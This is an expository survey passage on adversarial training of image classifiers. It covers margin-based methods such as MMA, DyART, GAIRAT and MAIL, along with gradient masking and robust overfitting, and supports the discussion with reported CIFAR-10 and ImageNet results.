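When a single point separates two classes, moving it away from one class moves it closer to the other. A deep network can bend its boundary away from an image from each class at the same time, so this conflict is not inevitable. How often it occurs can only be determined by measurement.

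### How often the boundary moves the wrong way

Xu and colleagues measured the speeds of the decision boundary in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from two partly trained models. One, trained on clean images, had 85% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The other, trained adversarially, had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They gave each model one adversarial training update on one batch, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. Because batch normalisation gives a network different decision boundaries in training and testing, they replaced it with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in the batch.

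They ran 100 iterations of FAB to find the closest boundary points and kept the roughly 85% that nearly satisfied the conditions for a local minimum of the distance. Among images with a margin below 8/255, the boundary was moving towards 28.8% of them in the first model and 29.4% in the second.

The measurement shows that an update can reduce the margins of vulnerable images even when those images are in the batch that produced it, but it provides little information about the cumulative effect. Because Xu and colleagues rescaled the speeds so that the largest was 1, the results give the share of images that lose margin but not how much they lose. The formula also describes an infinitely small step, while real steps are finite. An image that loses margin in one update may regain it in the next. If a batch contained 100 vulnerable images, sampling error would make a share of 29% uncertain by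 about nine percentage points either way.

A second experiment tracked the share over a whole training run. The share fell as training went on but never reached zero. In the same run, robust accuracy became higher on training images than on test images. Growing conflict on the training images therefore does not explain this gap, and Xu and colleagues leave open the connection between the conflict and the gap.

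The conflict may decline because the boundary becomes more flexible. *On robust overfitting* (2023) reports that as PGD training continues, adversarial perturbations of neighbouring points point in a wider range of directions. For a linear classifier, these perturbations would all be parallel. The paper conjectures that the boundary becomes smooth early in training and later becomes more complex to fit the perturbed training images. Such a boundary could move away from two images at once, even where a straight boundary could move away from one only by moving closer to the other.

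### When the budget exceeds the margin

Other images in the batch can cause an image's margin to shrink. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows that the margin can also shrink in an update that lowers the image's own worst-case loss.

Suppose the attack moves an image along a line, and the highest wrong logit minus the true one is δ − 1 at distance δ, so the margin is 1. With a budget of 2, training reduces this difference at δ = 2, where it starts at 1. An update that changes the function to δ − 1.5 and one that changes it to (δ − 0.5)/3 both lower the difference there to 0.5, so the loss at the edge of the budget is the same. But the first raises the margin to 1.5, and the second cuts it to 0.5.

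Ding and colleagues prove that if the budget equals an image's margin, an update that reduces this worst-case value cannot reduce the margin. If the budget is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on the margin. If it is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, so the margin may shrink. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the result holds approximately when the budget is small enough.

This suggests another reason to raise the budget gradually. Most margins are close to zero early in training, so a full budget exceeds nearly all of them. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a constant budget of 24/255 gave 10.9% clean accuracy, while raising it linearly over 50 epochs gave 58.4%.

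Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each image a perturbation budget equal to its current margin. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD with the budget stored the last time the image was used, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The distance to that point becomes the new stored budget. If this distance is below a limit d_max, the network trains on the boundary point with the cross-entropy loss. It trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. MMA also includes a loss on the correctly classified clean images, because without this term the loss became so flat around them that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

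Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under Euclidean perturbations. At the end of training with a fixed budget, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA. Fixed-budget training also pushed some margins beyond the budget. They write that it "gives up" on hard images and keeps enlarging the margins of easy ones.

In the maximum norm, MMA with d_max at 32/255 reached 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. Standard adversarial training at 8/255 reached 46.5% and 12.3%. These tests used 320 PGD attacks per image, some of them transferred from other networks. But in Xu and colleagues' later tests with AutoAttack, MMA was 9 points below standard adversarial training at 8/255.

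### DyART: training on the margins themselves

Xu and colleagues' own method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), follows from the speed formula. Since the formula holds for any velocity of the weights, it also gives the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, so a network can train on its margins directly. DyART adds a cost h(R) for each correctly classified image to the cross-entropy loss on clean images:

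$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\frac1\alpha e^{-\alpha R} & R<r_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \nabla_\theta h(R)=-\,e^{-\alpha R}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta)}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}\quad (R<r_0).$$

A step against this gradient raises the logit margin at the closest boundary point. The factor e^(−αR) is larger for smaller margins, so when two images pull the boundary in opposite directions, the more vulnerable one has more influence. Images with a margin above the threshold r₀ have no influence through this term.

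The exact margin would take too long to compute during training. At each iteration, FAB has to approximate the boundary between the true class and every other class, which takes one backward pass per class. DyART replaces the highest wrong logit with a smooth maximum over all the wrong logits, where z_j is the logit of class j:

$$\Phi(x)=z_y-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta z_j}.$$

The points where Φ is zero form a soft boundary. Approximating it takes only one backward pass per iteration, regardless of the number of classes. The soft margin, which is the distance to this boundary, is never larger than the true margin, so increasing the soft margin raises a lower bound on the true one. The soft boundary gets closer to the true boundary as β grows. With ten classes and β = 5, the setting used, the true logit margin on the soft boundary is at most (ln 9)/5, or about 0.44.

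Training begins with ten epochs on clean images, because the soft margin exists only where Φ is positive. Each later update has three stages.

1. The network classifies the batch, and DyART selects the images for which Φ is positive.
2. For each selected image, 20 iterations of the adapted FAB search for the closest point on the soft boundary. DyART discards the roughly 5% of points that fail a check of local optimality.
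3. The optimiser combines the gradient of the clean loss with the gradient of the margin cost. On CIFAR-10 the margin cost has a weight of 1,000.

The check in stage 2 omits a condition that is rarely met within 20 iterations, so the margins used in training are less exact than those in the speed measurements.

In a single update of the model trained on clean images, DyART reduced the share of images with margins below 4/255 that lost margin from 29.2% to 15.3%. Over a whole run, the conflict was also consistently lower than with standard training, though it never disappeared. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Each network is a WideResNet with weight averaging and early stopping.

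| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| DyART, α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 | 85.6 | 54.7 | 20.8 |
| DyART, α = 0, r₀ = 16/255 | 85.1 | 54.8 | 21.6 |
| DyART, α = 5, r₀ = 32/255 | 81.5 | 53.5 | 26.3 |

With its main settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, DyART gained 1.5 points over standard training at 8/255 with almost the same clean accuracy. It beat TRADES by only 0.4 points at that budget, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On TinyImageNet it reached 18.0% at 8/255, against 16.5% for standard training. An update took about 1.2 seconds, against 0.5 seconds for ten-step PGD.

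Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) point out in *Does simple trump complex?* that margin methods combine many elements and that nobody knows which ones contribute most to robustness. To find out, they start from a simpler loss, which estimates the margin with the same linear approximation as one DeepFool step, and add DyART's elements one at a time.

Xu and colleagues' own results suggest that prioritizing small margins does not improve robust accuracy. With α = 0, every image below the threshold has the same factor, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.8%, compared with 54.7% with α = 3. The similarity is not surprising, because with α = 3 the factor falls only from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at a margin of 16/255. Raising α to 8 increased clean accuracy to 86.4% but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 53.9%.

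The threshold r₀ mattered more, since raising it shifted robustness towards larger budgets and lowered clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues criticise MMA for treating all images alike, but DyART still outperformed MMA by almost 11 points when it didn't prioritise any images. Other differences must explain the gap, possibly including DyART's division by the steepness, which MMA treats as a constant.

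### GAIRAT: weighting images by attack steps

Weighting methods keep the ordinary PGD examples and change how much each image counts in the average loss. The best known is GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). The paper reports that even large networks did not reach zero robust error on the training images within 100 epochs. It concludes that their capacity is limited and that training should use it on images near the decision boundary.

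GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies it correctly. With K steps in total, the image's weight is

$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big),$$

divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. The constant λ shifts the curve, and a very large λ restores equal weights. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1, one that withstands five steps has 0.5, and one that withstands all ten has 0.00005. The ratio between the extremes is about 22,000, compared with 1.2 for DyART with α = 3. As in DyART, the weighting starts only after an initial period of unweighted training, because early boundaries carry little information.

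The paper reports that, for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8% at the best checkpoint, while clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Under 40-step PGD with five restarts, robust accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 51.3% for standard training. The paper acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all existing attacks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) modified PGD by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy loss, which changes the gradients that the attack follows. The change lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.8% to 43.9%, but raised the accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network from 46.7% to 52.6%. Under the strongest attack on each network, GAIRAT had 43.3% robust accuracy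 and the standard adversarially trained network had 46.1%.

AutoAttack gives a similar ranking. In Xu and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, GAIRAT reached 38.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and standard adversarial training reached 53.2%. GAIRAT's weighting therefore made the network less robust, even though it improved accuracy under ordinary PGD.

### How weighting can mask gradients

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested a GAIRAT-trained network against each of AutoAttack's attacks separately. The network withstood the version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss much better than it withstood FAB, Square Attack or the version of PGD with a scale-independent loss. This pattern is typical of gradient masking.

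Scaling the logits up strengthens the attack on GAIRAT, so the problem here is probably that the logits lie too close together. In the earlier example of gradient masking, by contrast, very large logits made the gradient round to zero. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of directions, one towards each wrong class, with the predicted probabilities as weights. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, one wrong class has 0.9, and the other eight have 0.5 each. Those eight together have more than five times the weight of the class at 0.9, so the attack moves in a compromise direction. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives the class at 0.9 almost seven times the weight of the other eight combined, so the attack moves mainly towards that class.

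GAIRAT's weights could plausibly produce such logits. In standard training, an image that stays correctly classified under attack still has a positive loss, and reducing that loss pushes the true logit further above the others. GAIRAT almost removes this effect and concentrates on images that the attack can flip, for which confident predictions lead to a high loss.

Using κ to measure vulnerability adds a second problem, because PGD both computes κ and generates the training examples. If PGD fails to find an existing adversarial example, the image counts as safe and has almost no influence on training, so the weakness remains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found an image on which PGD stopped making progress after about 14 steps and still had not succeeded after 50. The image therefore had the highest possible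 κ, even though a version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size flipped the prediction at step 15.

### MAIL: weighting by predicted probabilities

To avoid counting attack steps, Wang and colleagues use the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. Xu and colleagues call this method, MAIL, weighting by the logit margin, but the measure is a difference between probabilities. It varies continuously from −1 to 1, and MAIL normally computes it at the PGD example. For a probability margin P, the weight before normalisation is

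$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(P-b)}},$$

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls and b sets where. MAIL-AT applies the weights to standard adversarial training, with γ = 10 and b = −0.5. An image that the attack brings exactly to the boundary then has a weight of only 0.007. MAIL-TRADES uses the gentler values γ = 2 and b = 0, so the largest and smallest weights differ by a factor of about seven. It weights only the penalty for predictions that change under attack and leaves the loss on clean images unweighted.

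Wang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet at 8/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.8 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| GAIRAT | 86.3 | 58.7 | 40.3 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.8 | 58.9 | 47.1 |
| TRADES | 86.4 | 54.9 | 53.4 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 57.4 | 53.9 |

MAIL-AT gained more than nine points under PGD but was slightly worse than standard training under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES gained 0.5 points over TRADES under AutoAttack and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, it gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues used different settings and found the opposite ranking, with 50.1% for MAIL-TRADES and 54.3% for TRADES, so the benefit depends on the set-up.

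The sensitivity to rescaled logits remained even with a continuous measure. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL tends to fall as the attack scales the logits up. It suggests that earlier methods were designed for robustness to PGD because AutoAttack was fairly new. Its method, SOVR, changes the loss for important images and is designed for robustness to AutoAttack instead.

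### Later weights and budgets

Other later methods also address the weakness against stronger attacks. ARoW, proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, regularises less robust images more strongly, and its robustness was stable across AutoAttack's four attacks. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports higher robust accuracy than GAIRAT and MAIL-AT under PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Its method also did better on CIFAR-10 against attacks that use only the network's outputs, so uninformative gradients cannot mislead them.

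Another group of methods changes the perturbation instead of the weight. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* runs PGD at the full budget, then interpolates between the clean image and the resulting adversarial image to control how far the training example lies beyond the decision boundary. MMA similarly searches along the attack direction, but stops at the boundary.

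*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) sets the perturbation budget by how much of each perturbation runs along the surface on which natural images lie, rather than by distance from the decision boundary. The half of the batch with the larger components along this surface receives the full budget, and the other half receives none. Because the second half stays clean, the method does not need to run another attack.

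*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the network's confidence and sets each image's perturbation budget by its rank, instead of using the usual fixed 8/255. It also adjusts the target labels so that training does not reinforce wrong predictions. Separating the effects of these two changes would require a comparison with fixed labels.

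## Robust overfitting: what happens and under which conditions

Many of the robust accuracies compared so far come from a run's best checkpoint or from a run that stopped early. The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of method, because adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images late in training. Rice and colleagues documented this by training more than 75 networks, most of them well past the point where test robustness peaked.

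### The CIFAR-10 curve

Their main example repeats Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, using a WideResNet and ten-step PGD at 8/255. Training looks normal for the first 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.1. At epoch 100 the learning rate drops to 0.01, and the robust test error soon falls to its minimum of 43.2%. It then rises, despite a second learning rate cut at epoch 150, and ends at 51.4%, while the robust training loss keeps falling. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the final network misclassifies about 820 more under attack than the best checkpoint does.

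Robust accuracy peaks early in other runs too. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and found its best checkpoint at epoch 108. The model's robust accuracy then fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

Clean error in the WideResNet instead falls from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so the network has not become worse at recognising ordinary images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a network classifies correctly under 20-step PGD at the best checkpoint but not at the final one. The final network still classifies these images correctly without an attack. Their margins are still positive but have shrunk below the perturbation budget.

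### Other datasets, norms and attacks

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets and in both norms. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
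| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

The rise is smaller in the Euclidean norm on the three small datasets. This may be due more to the size of the budget than to the norm, since the Euclidean budget is much smaller.

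The ImageNet rows are less certain. For these, Rice and colleagues continued training published robust networks at low learning rates. The curves are very noisy, and in the maximum norm the robust error over the last five epochs has a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Clean error also rises sharply, so the decline is broader than in the CIFAR-10 run. The paper gives the Euclidean budget on ImageNet as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. Only 3 makes sense with the attack's step size of 0.5.

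Changing the training attack or the loss does not prevent robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with maximum-norm perturbations, robust test error rose from 53.7% to 59.8% with FGSM training and from 45.0% to 50.6% with TRADES. FGSM training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses robustness to stronger attacks, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, robustness on the training images keeps improving.

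### Learning-rate schedules

Because the best checkpoint comes so soon after the first learning-rate cut, Rice and colleagues suspected that the abrupt change caused robust overfitting, and they tried four smoother schedules on a ResNet-18. The first lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs. The second lowered it linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150, and the third followed a cosine curve down to zero. The fourth, a cyclic schedule, raised the rate to 0.2 and then lowered it to zero.

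The more gradual learning rate schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and the best checkpoint from each was worse than the best from step decay. A sudden cut in the learning rate brings a large improvement within a few epochs, before much overfitting has happened. A gradual cut spreads the improvement over more epochs, so overfitting sets in before the improvement is complete.

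Tuning the step decay schedule lowered the best robust error only slightly, from 46.7% with the standard schedule to 46.0% with the learning rate cut to 0.006 instead of 0.01. Cutting the rate only to 0.05 raised the error to 49.3%, and making the cut at epoch 60 raised it to 47.4%. Robust overfitting remained in all of these runs.

Robust overfitting can also begin without an abrupt cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, the robust test error began to rise before any cut. With perturbations bounded in the Euclidean norm, it began to rise after only nine epochs. Rice and colleagues infer that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the rate on SVHN was below it from the start.

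A short schedule can end before the decline starts. With FGSM training and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, the final network had a robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. But fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and more made it overfit.

### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the final one. Choosing that checkpoint requires a validation set of held-out images, because robustness on the training images never declines. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test images.

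Early stopping also changed how newer algorithms compare with PGD training. Researchers generally regarded TRADES, with its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, as a substantial improvement over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. The published TRADES code trains for 76 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epoch 75, so it stops almost exactly where robustness peaks. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as the published TRADES result, PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3%. Under Rice and colleagues' own slightly stronger attack, the error was 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

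Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. Their evidence that it matches TRADES is strong, but it relies on PGD attacks to measure robustness. When Xu and colleagues tested early-stopped networks with AutoAttack, TRADES still led PGD training by 1.1 points. Early stopping therefore explains most of TRADES's apparent advantage, though perhaps not all of it.

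Early stopping usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. With maximum-norm adversarial training, the best checkpoint's clean error was 0.5 points higher than the final network's on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the best checkpoint had both lower clean error and lower robust error. Early stopping also requires holding out 1,000 training images and attacking them at every checkpoint, which takes little compute compared with attacking the training set. A more serious limitation is that it only prevents a loss of robustness and cannot turn further progress on the training images into robustness on new ones.

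### Wider networks

Robust overfitting is surprising partly because, in ordinary training, large networks tend to keep improving on test data as they get bigger and train longer. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. If training longer had the same effect as enlarging the network, robust test error should eventually fall again too.

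Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of different widths. Double descent appeared as the width increased, and the widest networks were the most robust. At a width factor of 10, the robust error was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the end of training. At 20, the largest that fitted on their hardware, both errors were lower, at 41.8% and 48.8%, but a gap of 7 points remained. At every width, the best checkpoint had a higher robust error on the training images than the final network did. So widening the network improves robustness to new images, while training past the best checkpoint reduces it, even though both allow a closer fit to the training set.

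### Regularisation, augmentation and unlabelled images

Rice and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies for overfitting also work against robust overfitting. They tried penalties on the absolute values (ℓ1) or squares (ℓ2) of the weights. They also tried two kinds of data augmentation: cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. Finally, they added 500,000 images from another collection, labelled by a classifier trained on clean images. The table gives test errors in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the best setting of each method.

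| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Additional images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 23.0 |

The paper reports two different values for the final error with the ℓ2 penalty, both well above the error with early stopping. Weak penalties did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong ones eliminated the gap between training and test error only by making the network fit the training images badly too. Cutout had a similar problem. With mixup, robust test error tended to fall throughout training, but the curve was noisy and the final clean error was high. Combining any of these four methods with early stopping improved on early stopping alone by at most a fraction of a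 percentage point.

Training with the additional images was the exception, because the smoothed test curve was fairly flat after convergence. The 6.9-point gap between the best and final results therefore comes mainly from fluctuation rather than a steady decline. Robust error varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered. Later work obtained larger gains from augmentation than one would expect from these runs.

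### The perturbation budget

Robust overfitting depends strongly on the budget. Yu, Han and colleagues (*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, 2022) trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at its own training budget. They saw no robust overfitting at small budgets and pronounced overfitting at large ones. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the effect was mild at 2/255 and grew more severe up to 8/255.

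Above 8/255 the drop seems to shrink again. The table gives robust accuracy in Wei and colleagues' runs, in per cent.

| Training budget | Best | Final | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

However, the three networks lose about the same fraction of their robustness. Much of the apparent improvement at large budgets could be because there was less robustness to lose.

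Wei and colleagues attribute the pattern to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help rule out other classes but also raise the logit of a wrong class, so a network already close to zero training loss can reduce that loss further by relying on them less. Between the best checkpoint and the last, their measure of how much the classes share features fell from 25.6 to 9.0 at a budget of 8/255 and from 17.5 to 8.4 at 16/255, but hardly changed at 2/255. On their account, a very large budget keeps the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. The measure and robust accuracy fall together, but comparing checkpoints doesn't establish that one causes the other.

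### The size and make-up of the training set

A smaller training set normally makes overfitting worse. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) found that the set's contents matter more than its size, at least up to the size of the usual datasets. They ranked the training images by learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies an image correctly under attack. Images with low stability often look ambiguous, and their content may not match the label well. The ranking was similar across architectures, training methods and random starts.

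Dong and colleagues then trained new networks on smaller and smaller subsets. Robust overfitting remained prominent at every size when they removed images at random. When they removed the least stable images first, it shrank and then vanished once they had removed about 30% of CIFAR-10 for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES. With PGD training, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10 in this order and lose less than one percentage point of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint.

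Training on the stable half of CIFAR-10 can therefore produce almost no robust overfitting while training on the unstable half produces a great deal, even though both halves have the same number of images per class. Less data doesn't always mean more overfitting, but size still matters, because the 500,000 additional images in Rice and colleagues' experiment prevented a severe decline. Theories of memorisation address why a minority of difficult images should do so much damage.

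### Vision transformers and pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them, can underfit instead. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the large transformer ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and it reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images. Starting from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet images improved the fit and raised robust accuracy by about 20 points. Even with pretraining, ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, unless they limited the length of the gradient.

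Once a transformer can fit the data, longer training stops helping. Training for 80 epochs instead of 40 did not improve either of two pretrained transformers and may have made them less robust. But both schedules first lowered the learning rate only four or five epochs before the end, which has much the same effect as early stopping. These runs therefore provide little evidence about long training at a low learning rate, which is when convolutional networks lose robustness.

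In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe vision transformers as particularly prone to overfitting in adversarial training because they have so many parameters. Their method fine-tunes only the roughly 5% of layers with the sharpest loss, and typically raises clean and robust accuracy by around 5%. This gain is only indirect evidence of overfitting, since they also argue that freezing the other layers makes optimisation easier. Wei and colleagues found more direct evidence in DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, which showed the same loss of shared features between its best and final checkpoints.

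A close fit to the training set need not harm robustness, however. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified transformer in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. In their data model, one patch of each image carries a signal of length ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the other patches are random noise. If N is the number of training images and SNR the ratio of signal to noise, then for small budgets the network can reach a robust training loss near zero and still be robust on new images, provided that N · SNR² is above some constant. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio thus requires four times as many images. For a budget τ per patch and patches with d values, the robust test error is at most

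$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big),$$

where C is a constant. A budget of half the signal's length cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. At moderate budgets the attention mechanism also stops learning, so the transformer behaves like a linear model and needs a stronger signal. Once the budget is as long as the signal, the attack can erase it, and no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

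In experiments on synthetic data, networks trained to a very low robust loss were robust on test data when there were enough images and a strong enough signal, but not otherwise, which matched the predicted boundary. But these training sets had between 2 and 22 images, and Zhang and colleagues added artificial noise for the tests on real photographs. The rising test error in Rice and colleagues' experiments suggests that, at 8/255, the usual image datasets don't meet the theory's conditions for harmless overfitting.

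### Unseen classes and unseen perturbations

Robust overfitting concerns new images of the classes that the network trained on, under the same kind of attack as in training. Other studies use similar names for different generalization gaps. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for example, tests whether pretrained networks fine-tuned against perturbations in the maximum norm also withstand blur, noise and perturbations in other norms. A network could do badly on that test even if its robustness to the original attack on new images never declined during training.

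In vision-language models such as CLIP, a different gap appears, between the classes seen in training and unseen classes. These models classify an image by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning adapts such a model by training a few vectors that replace the words around the class name, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Adversarial prompt tuning does this on perturbed images. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on some classes of a dataset and tested them on both those classes and the remaining ones. As training went on, the robust test loss fell or stayed stable for the classes seen in training but rose for the unseen ones.

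Chen and colleagues call this "robust generalization overfitting" and distinguish it from robust overfitting. By Rice and colleagues' definition, these prompts do not overfit, because they stay robust on new images of the training classes. But they lose the ability to transfer that robustness to other classes, which an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier never has to do.

The loss is large. The table gives average robust accuracy (%) over 11 datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255. TeCoA is an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model, used here without prompt tuning.

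| Method | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no prompt tuning | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| Standard adversarial prompt tuning | 27.4 | 11.0 |
| ADAPT | 27.5 | 15.7 |

Chen and colleagues' remedy, ADAPT, trains separate decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts that work only for the seen classes, and pushes the main prompt away from these decoys. A second term keeps the main prompt close to ordinary hand-written text. Without it, robust accuracy on unseen classes falls to 12.5%, so much of the benefit comes from staying near the original prompts. The full method still scores slightly below TeCoA on unseen classes, so it prevents most of the damage from tuning but adds no robustness there.

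## What the drop in learning rate sets off

Cutting the learning rate seems to help robustness at first and then harm it. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, robust test error fell to its minimum soon after the first cut and then rose. An explanation of robust overfitting therefore has to account for the sudden improvement as well as the slow decline that follows it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, tested whether the cut in learning rate causes the overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, for up to 1,000 epochs. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1, robust accuracy stayed about level and no overfitting appeared. When they cut the rate, overfitting began at once, whichever epoch they chose. They also varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, from none to a factor of 20, and larger cuts caused more overfitting.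 Only the learning rate differed between these runs, so in this set-up the cut triggers the decline. How it does so is less clear, and there are two detailed accounts.

### A game between the optimiser and the attack

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game in which the optimiser lowers the loss and the attack raises it. A smaller learning rate strengthens the optimiser while the attack stays the same. They explain what goes wrong using the distinction between robust and non-robust features that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. A feature is a function f of the image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over clean images is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attack chooses the worst perturbation of each image. A faint texture common in photographs of cats is useful but not robust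 if a change of 8/255 can add or erase it.

At a high learning rate, the attack and the network are in balance. The attack adds cat texture to a photograph of a dog, and the network classifies the image correctly only if the dog's robust features are strong enough. After the learning rate drops, the network can bend its decision boundary more finely around individual training images, so it learns to label the perturbed photograph "dog" despite the texture, and in doing so falsely associates cat texture with dogs. This makes new photographs of cats easier to attack. Previously the attack had to add features of another class to them, but now it can push the prediction towards "dog" by adding more cat texture.

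To test whether the network memorises such features, Wang and colleagues attacked the training images at epoch 60 and kept the perturbed images that the network misclassified. Without a cut in the learning rate, networks from epoch 150 onwards classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With the cut, the networks classified most of them correctly, but the improvement did not carry over to test images.

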